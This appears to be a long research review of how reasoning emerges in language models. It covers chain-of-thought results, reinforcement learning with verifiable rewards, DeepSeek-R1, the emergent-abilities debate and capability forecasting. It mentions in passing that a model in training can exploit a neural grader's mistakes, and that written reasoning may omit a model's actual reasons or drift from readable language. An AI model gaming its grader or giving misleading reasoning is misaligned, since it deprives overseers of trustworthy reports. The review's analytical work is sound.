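Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a network of fixed depth that writes T steps can carry out any calculation that takes T logic gates. The network can work out one gate per token and read back the earlier results. The proof shows that suitable steps exist, but training might still fail to find them.

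They also trained small models to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Models that had to answer at once mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down the order after each shuffle could solve the task. Models that learned from the same intermediate orders but couldn't read their own results back did much worse. So the benefit came from reading the results back, not just from the extra training.

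The benefit of writing out steps depends on the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models that had no special reasoning training, first allowing only a short answer and then asking for written steps. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests knowledge.

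| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | MMLU, answer only | MMLU, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 84.4% |

When models wrote out their reasoning steps, their scores rose by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K but by less than five on MMLU. The models may have seen some MMLU questions in training, which would make written steps unnecessary for those questions.

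### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight solved problems with written-out working before each question. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The eight-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, because small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

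The team also tested whether the content and placement of the steps mattered. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of the problems without steps and 14.3% with them. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. Extra tokens helped only when they held intermediate results that the model could use before answering.

The size threshold has since fallen. Llama-3.1-8B is about as large as the smallest PaLM, yet written steps raised its score by 60 points in Kurtulush's test. The newer small models were evidently trained in a way that lets them use such steps. Size still mattered for writing code, where steps raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's score by 23 points and lowered the smaller Qwen's by 29.

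### Learning from answers that a program can check

A prompt can only bring out solutions that a model is already likely to write. Reinforcement learning changes how likely they are. In the version that developers use for mathematics and code, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several different solutions to the same question.
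2. A program scores each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The training software works out each solution's "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then attempts new questions.

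The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this formula for the advantage of solution i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right solution would get only 0.58, so a right solution has more influence when right solutions are rare. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

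The update then maximises this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of solution i under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the right solution's term grows from 1.73 to 2.08 as the solution becomes 20% more likely, then stops, so one lucky sample can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

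Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so a sound step becomes less likely along with the faulty ones if the solution later goes wrong. Good steps become more likely overall only over many samples.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained by this method and described how it had done so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary language model and saw no human-written solutions during this training. At each of 10,400 steps, it wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the solutions, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

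On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version of DeepSeek's paper gave the final figure as 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also wrote longer solutions, checking its work and changing its approach more often, though the training didn't explicitly reward either. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution.

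R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on solved examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train smaller models, a technique called distillation.

This kind of training has since become central to how developers build reasoning models. Scores on research-level physics have risen steeply since early 2025, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models, more text or better tools.

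### Spending more computation on an answer

A model that reasons in written steps can also use more steps to answer a question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use extra computation on a question: continuing one line of reasoning for longer, sampling several complete solutions and then voting on or checking them, and searching among partial solutions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple curve based on experiments from 2024:

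accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

On this curve, every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. If a model scores 50% with 1,000 tokens and each doubling adds five points, it needs 16,000 tokens to reach 70%. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%, and on many tasks it flattens much sooner.

Voting, which means sampling many answers and choosing the most common, can help a lot when answers are easy to compare. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), PaLM solved 43.0% of GSM8K problems with one attempt at each and 70.1% by voting over 40 answers. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer is often the most common.

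Recent measurements on harder tasks show smaller gains. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on FrontierPhysics was about four percentage points higher at the highest effort setting than at the one just below. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks agents to organise scattered information into a hierarchy, GPT-5.6 Terra scored one point lower at high effort, a difference well within the range expected by chance. But high effort used only 12% more tokens, about a sixth of a doubling, so little gain would be expected even if scores rose steeply with token use. Combining three runs by voting changed the score by half a point at most, while picking the best run with the answer key would have added 4.5 points.

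Models also become less accurate on very hard problems, even when they reason for longer. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 83.8% on the easiest to 5.7% on the hardest, although the models tested wrote several times as much on the hard ones. These figures compare different puzzles, so they don't show that extra tokens are useless on any one puzzle. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found little sign that larger models need much less text within the family of models it studied.

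### Does the training create abilities or make them reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts per question. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the share of questions solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version. In another experiment, accuracy on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

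Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of its attempts and another in 1%. Given 256 attempts at each, it has a 99% chance of solving the first at least once and a 92% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first success rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

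With hundreds of attempts, a base model could be getting answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. However, a distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

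*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure. When it counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained models did better than the base models for any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found few lucky guesses when they read the reasoning themselves, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

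*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that the score for 256 attempts falls because continued training on problems the model can already solve narrows its range of solutions, whether or not it is also learning something new. The study followed a set of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and training made a fair number of them solvable. Some of this could be luck. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and the base model would have a 23% chance of solving it in another 256.

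Longer training seems to help in some areas. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), in ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged training, the model kept learning to solve more problems on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike its training questions, but stopped improving on others.

### Combining skills that a model already has

The clearest evidence that models can learn new skills through reinforcement learning comes from invented tasks, where researchers control what a model knows beforehand. Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models separate functions f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning and could apply this skill in new settings.

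Other experiments had similar results. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown puzzles, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with new arrangements of the operations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model scored 69% on three-part problems after training on two-part ones, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

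But the effect isn't dependable. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but it didn't teach the model to combine skills if the model hadn't already been trained on combined examples.

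In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation that fits both kinds of result. Qu trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52841 gives 28415 and then 58415. Qu also trained some models on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the operations, then used the same reinforcement learning on all the models, with sequences of two to four operations.

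| Model | Mixed examples seen first | Right on one attempt: before, after | Solved within 64 attempts: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0%, 48% | 0%, 50% |

Every model in the table could do each operation alone almost perfectly. Yet without mixed examples, two of the three learned nothing, because they never produced a fully correct answer to reward. Gemma, the third model, did learn. Qu found that before training it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for it to start learning.

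Training mainly made Qwen3 more reliable when it followed 300 mixed examples, but when it followed 100, it also greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, depending on what the model can do when training starts. The test of single operations was less informative than Qu had hoped, because some models that scored zero on G alone still learned the combinations after seeing enough mixed examples.

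A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in principle any base model could already write any proof. This makes "the ability was already there" a weaker claim than it sounds. An ability matters in practice only if it appears within a realistic number of attempts, so raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two gives the user something new. The difficulty is getting the first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's reach give it nothing to learn from. Easier problems, a few worked examples or a stronger model's solutions can all provide a starting point.

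This evidence doesn't settle what happened in GPT-6 Astra. The mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study had up to 32 billion parameters, and Qu's had fewer than two billion. Outsiders can't sample Astra's base model hundreds of times to see what it could do before further training.

### Are the examples in the prompt doing the work?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that most of the apparent emergent abilities came from solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues' summary of the paper, models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA did little better than chance on complex tasks without such examples. On this view, only the ability to pick up a pattern from examples grew with scale.

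This argument is a fair warning about the early evidence, including GPT-3's arithmetic tests, which put solved sums before each question, but it doesn't fit reasoning models well. Even in 2022, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0% when researchers told it to think step by step without giving it examples, although eight examples raised the score further. R1-Zero's prompt contained only the question and instructions on where to put the reasoning and the answer. A weaker version of the argument could still hold if models use patterns from the many worked solutions in their training text. But that would explain how they learned to reason, and wouldn't show that they lack the ability.

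### From mathematics and code to physics and standards

Much of this training uses mathematics and code because programs can check them easily. It is harder to establish how far the benefit spreads to other subjects. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published scores from each stage of R1's training. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 59% to 74% and the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 66% to 71%. A score for following instructions stayed at 72%. The gain in science can't be clearly attributed to training on mathematics and code, since the training may have included science questions too.

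Multi-step reasoning suits physics because much of physics consists of long calculations. In the early-2025 test of theoretical physics, OpenAI's reasoning models solved some research-level problems, while GPT-4o solved none. But reasoning doesn't supply missing facts or guarantee that a model will notice when a formula stops applying. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also cites work in which reasoning learned this way helped much less with general question answering than with problems that have checkable answers.

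Gains from reasoning training can carry over unevenly to work with technical standards. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4o at finding weaknesses in mobile network specifications, but DeepSeek-R1 did not, despite its extensive training on checkable answers. Kurtulush's results suggest one reason why reasoning might not help with many questions about standards. Answering a question about what one clause says mostly takes knowledge or lookup, and written steps add little to either. Written steps should matter more when a question requires following a rule through several clauses, but nobody seems to have measured that directly.

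*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks. A developer who wants a model to find gaps in specifications should therefore train it on whole checks, not only on separate questions about terms and clauses.

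### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

For hard calculations, the answer often depends on the steps the model writes. Writing steps after the answer did not improve LaMDA's accuracy, and when Wei and colleagues read 50 of its solutions that reached the correct answer, the reasoning was sound in 48. The answer depends less on written steps when the questions are easier. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of MMLU questions correctly without writing any steps, so the steps it does write may not affect its answer.

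Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, because a right answer earns the same reward whether or not a reader can follow the steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model could in principle drift any distance from ordinary language and still earn the maximum reward. It adds that this needn't happen in practice, citing evidence that such training tends to change a model as little as it can. R1-Zero showed a mild form of drift when it mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by rewarding reasoning in a single language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

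A physicist can still check a written derivation line by line, and if every line holds, the result holds, however the model reached it. This doesn't work for a judgement, such as which of two conflicting experiments to trust. A reader would want to know the model's actual reasons for the judgement, and its written explanation may leave them out even if it sounds plausible.

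## Whether sudden jumps come from the scoring, and whether they can be forecast

A long calculation is right only if every step is right, and most tests score only the final answer. A model that improves steadily can therefore look as if it has suddenly learned something new.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss depends on the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns a mark only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

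accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, per-token accuracy rises by about a quarter, while whole-answer accuracy rises more than eightfold. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises, so a graph of it would show no jump.

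Small tests exaggerate the effect. If p is 50%, a model gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 tries, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test. Researchers also tend to have few models to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four versions of GPT-3, the largest of which had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Gradual improvement looks sudden if it all happens between two model sizes that far apart.

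### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

The team had the four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples before each question. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make the answer correct. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the small models got fully correct answers more often than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

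They next examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under any reasonable scoring method. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring methods produced jumps. In a separate, hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases were scored by either exact match or multiple-choice marking, which is based only on the option the model ranks highest. On some multiple-choice tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth.

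Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps in BIG-bench by dividing the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. They counted only ratios above 100, so a score that rises from 0 to 80% doesn't count as a jump if its typical step is one percentage point. Berti and colleagues call this threshold stringent, and they also deny that the jumps in the arithmetic results disappear when the scoring changes.

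In the last test, the team tried to create jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted only images whose error was below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the team gave credit only if every character in a set was right.

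The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps in language models. The evidence for the second claim comes from arithmetic and BIG-bench tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to some of the abilities that others had claimed, and they don't argue that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### When only the exact answer counts

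Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that some jumps become smooth under a score that gives partial credit, but doubts that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still no use, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

Whether a jump is "real" therefore depends on the question, and much of the disagreement between Wei and Schaeffer comes from asking different questions. A physicist who needs a correct Page time can't use an answer with half its digits right, so a rise in accuracy from 11% to 60% is a real and rather sudden change for that physicist. The change inside the model may still have been gradual.

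Wei points to BIG-bench tasks where performance jumps at the same model size even when the scoring gives partial credit. On a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply. Wei also responds to the complaint that the graphs usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale. One of the best-known jumps, between 7 and 13 billion parameters, was still visible on a linear scale.

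### What the formula assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens aren't independent, and in an appendix that the error rate isn't constant across tokens. Both assumptions can matter a lot. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on average and each answer has ten tokens. The formula gives 35% of answers fully right. The actual share could be zero, if every answer contains exactly one mistake, or 90%, if all the mistakes fall in a tenth of the answers. Real mistakes often cluster, because a missed carry can spoil several digits of a sum and a wrong equation spoils everything after it.

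A more basic assumption is that p rises smoothly for the task, and a smooth average loss doesn't guarantee that. Gu and colleagues' models, for example, learned the invented biographies suddenly as model size increased. Each fact was short, so a long answer can't explain the jump.

### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

The strongest evidence that scoring alone does not explain sudden jumps comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model did as well as a larger one once it had trained long enough to reach the same loss.

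Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 11%. The four were the knowledge test MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues think these four are harder than the other eight.

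To check whether the scoring caused the jump, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the models gave to the correct option. These scores also stayed at chance until the same point. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that MMLU and the CommonsenseQA test still showed emergence under a smooth, probability-based score.

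The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 therefore show an ability. They suspect that the same thing happened in the LaMDA results, where they estimate that only the largest model beat chance. That estimate relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

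The finding also has limits. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Du and colleagues didn't try a smooth score on the word problems, where p^L could still explain the flat stretch. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and training text.

A threshold in loss does help to explain why thresholds in size keep moving. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. Setting this equal to a threshold η gives the smallest model that has the ability:

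N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training on more or better text lowers the loss for models of every size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

### A derivation with 20 steps

The formula works for steps as well as tokens. If a derivation has 20 steps and each is right with the same probability, the chance of finishing without a mistake is p^20:

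| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

This may partly explain why physics scores rose so quickly. The best model solved 18% of TPBench's research-level problems in early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval in October 2026. If every problem in both tests had 20 steps, the chance of getting each step right would have had to rise from about 92% to 99.9%.

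That calculation illustrates a possible cause but doesn't establish it. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and nobody has counted the steps or measured how often each one fails. A model that checks its work can also catch a mistake before giving its answer. If the calculation is right, the progress was still substantial, because mistakes would have fallen from about one step in 12 to one in 1,000.

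### Predicting an ability before any model has it

A smooth curve is useful for forecasting only if someone has found the right quantity to plot and can extend the curve to models that don't exist yet. The scoring argument therefore doesn't establish Schaeffer's claim about artificial general intelligence, in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

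Forecasting an ability is much easier once some models already do better than chance. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Snell and colleagues, who cite that work, took on the harder problem of predicting when an ability will appear using only models that don't have it.

Their method relies on fine-tuning models on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss, meaning that a weaker model is enough, and that more examples move this point further. They described accuracy as flat until the loss reaches a value E and rising in a straight line after that, and fitted this curve for E:

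E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a prediction of when ordinary models will acquire the ability.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using only checkpoints of the three-billion-parameter version to predict when larger ones would acquire four abilities. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the better checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked. It needed about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of recognising grammatical sentences.

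This is a short warning. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering a loss of 2.0 by 0.1 takes about twice as many parameters, so a twofold lead is barely more than the error the team allowed. Developers also increase model size in large steps. Wei notes that Google's PaLM models grew about eightfold from one size to the next, so with a fourfold lead, developers could miss an ability that first appears in the next model.

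Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.16% of them or less, and the team predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The prediction remains untested because checking it would take a much larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same text. The method needs fine-tuning examples of the ability in question, and it may work less well for agents, which combine many skills. The team does not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold.

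### Predicting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense, without training any new models. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the most important one, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of computation.

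They then used an S-shaped curve to relate scores on each harder task to the three numbers. They fitted the curve to weaker models, in most cases those trained with no more computation than the smallest LLaMA 2, and tested it on stronger ones. Four of the tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, had been on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth, and the curve predicted them well. Predictions from training computation alone were much worse. The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks using data from weaker models.

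Few forecasts in this field have been tested as cleanly as the curves Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024. By September they had results for 20 models released since then, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the curves still fitted well.

But the curves predict one score from other scores, so a forecaster who wants to use them for a future model first has to predict how it will do on the standard tests. The method also needs some models that already do slightly better than chance, so it can locate the steep part of a rise only after the rise has begun. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites evidence that training on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is.

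### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer returned to the subject a year later in a less optimistic paper with Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They followed individual multiple-choice questions across five model families to find where predictability is lost.

A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets 45%. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option too, and those probabilities fluctuate a lot as models grow. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the answer to each question still depends on whether any single wrong option has a higher probability than the correct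 one.

The team measured how closely the score on each question tracked training computation. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the team counted only the probabilities of the answer choices, and it was lower still for accuracy. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, didn't help, although the 2023 paper had suggested that continuous scores would probably make forecasts more accurate.

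Irregular trends are common on other kinds of task too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, for example, one group's models improved steadily, while another group's, which were given fewer answer options, did not. The paper used data from only two projects, so 39% is not a general success rate for forecasting.

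Current frontier models are also harder to forecast because developers train them on instructions and reasoning after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling* points out that this later training can shift scores substantially without changing the amount of computation that scaling laws use as their input. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models can reach with a given amount of computation, rather than a single expected score. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

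### Recent forecasts that time has tested

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well agents would do at the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then used that rating to predict its score. They expected 87% from the best agents and 54% from agents built with little effort to get the most out of the model. They warned that these forecasts might be too low, because the method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

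*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best agents had reached 96% to 97% by July 2026. This result is too late to settle whether the forecast of 87% was right for January, but it shows that if the forecast was too high, it was early by about half a year at most. That is a useful degree of accuracy. However, agents could already fix many of these faults when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, so they were predicting how fast an existing ability would improve, not the appearance of a new one.

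Howe (2026) tried to predict the arrival of an ability more directly in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, training 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. The seed can determine when a model acquires an ability, or whether it does at all. The ability studied was induction, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text and depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Howe could predict almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction from when this component formed, typically about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 from the component.

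The warning sign can also be false. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked ten models from learning induction. The component that looks back formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave none. Howe recorded the predictions before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method works only when researchers already know which component an ability depends on, and nobody has identified those components for solving physics problems or finding faults in a standard.

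### Why this matters for checks before release

Developers test models before release to decide what safeguards the models need. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 paper cites early safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to explain why developers need to anticipate their models' future abilities. Snell and colleagues add that policymakers need time to prepare for abilities such as deception, helping to make biological weapons, or running malicious software. If an ability is discovered only after release, decisions based on the earlier tests will not have taken it into account.

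Most obviously, this can happen when nobody has tested for the ability. Wei points out that people haven't tried every possible task, so they don't know everything existing models can do. People may also get more out of a released model without changing it, for example by prompting it to write out its reasoning or giving it tools.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning as a forecasting method, but their results also mean that a model can score at chance when prompted and do much better after training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it in this way. Testers who rely on prompts alone could therefore miss an ability that a small amount of training would bring out. They can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the model themselves before release.

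The scoring argument also matters in practice here, because a model that scores zero may still have a small success rate. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, there is a 61% chance that all 50 attempts in a test will fail. Someone who makes 300 attempts after release has a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters most when the person can easily tell which attempt worked, as with breaking into a computer.

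Testers can also score each stage of a multi-stage task separately. They would then see successive models make fewer mistakes at each stage, even while those models still usually failed the whole task.

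## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Scores measure only a model's output. To see what changed inside the network, researchers compare checkpoints from just before and just after a model first gets a task right. In small models, much of the change is in the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw information from.

For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. It then mixes in information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights for a whole text make up the head's attention pattern.

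### Fifty small models and a repeated string

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten versions of each size with different random seeds.

In one test, the model read a string ending in 9, then the same string again without the 9, and had to supply the missing token. The team looked for the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's top choice. All ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task by the end of training, but some smaller versions never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but versions of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

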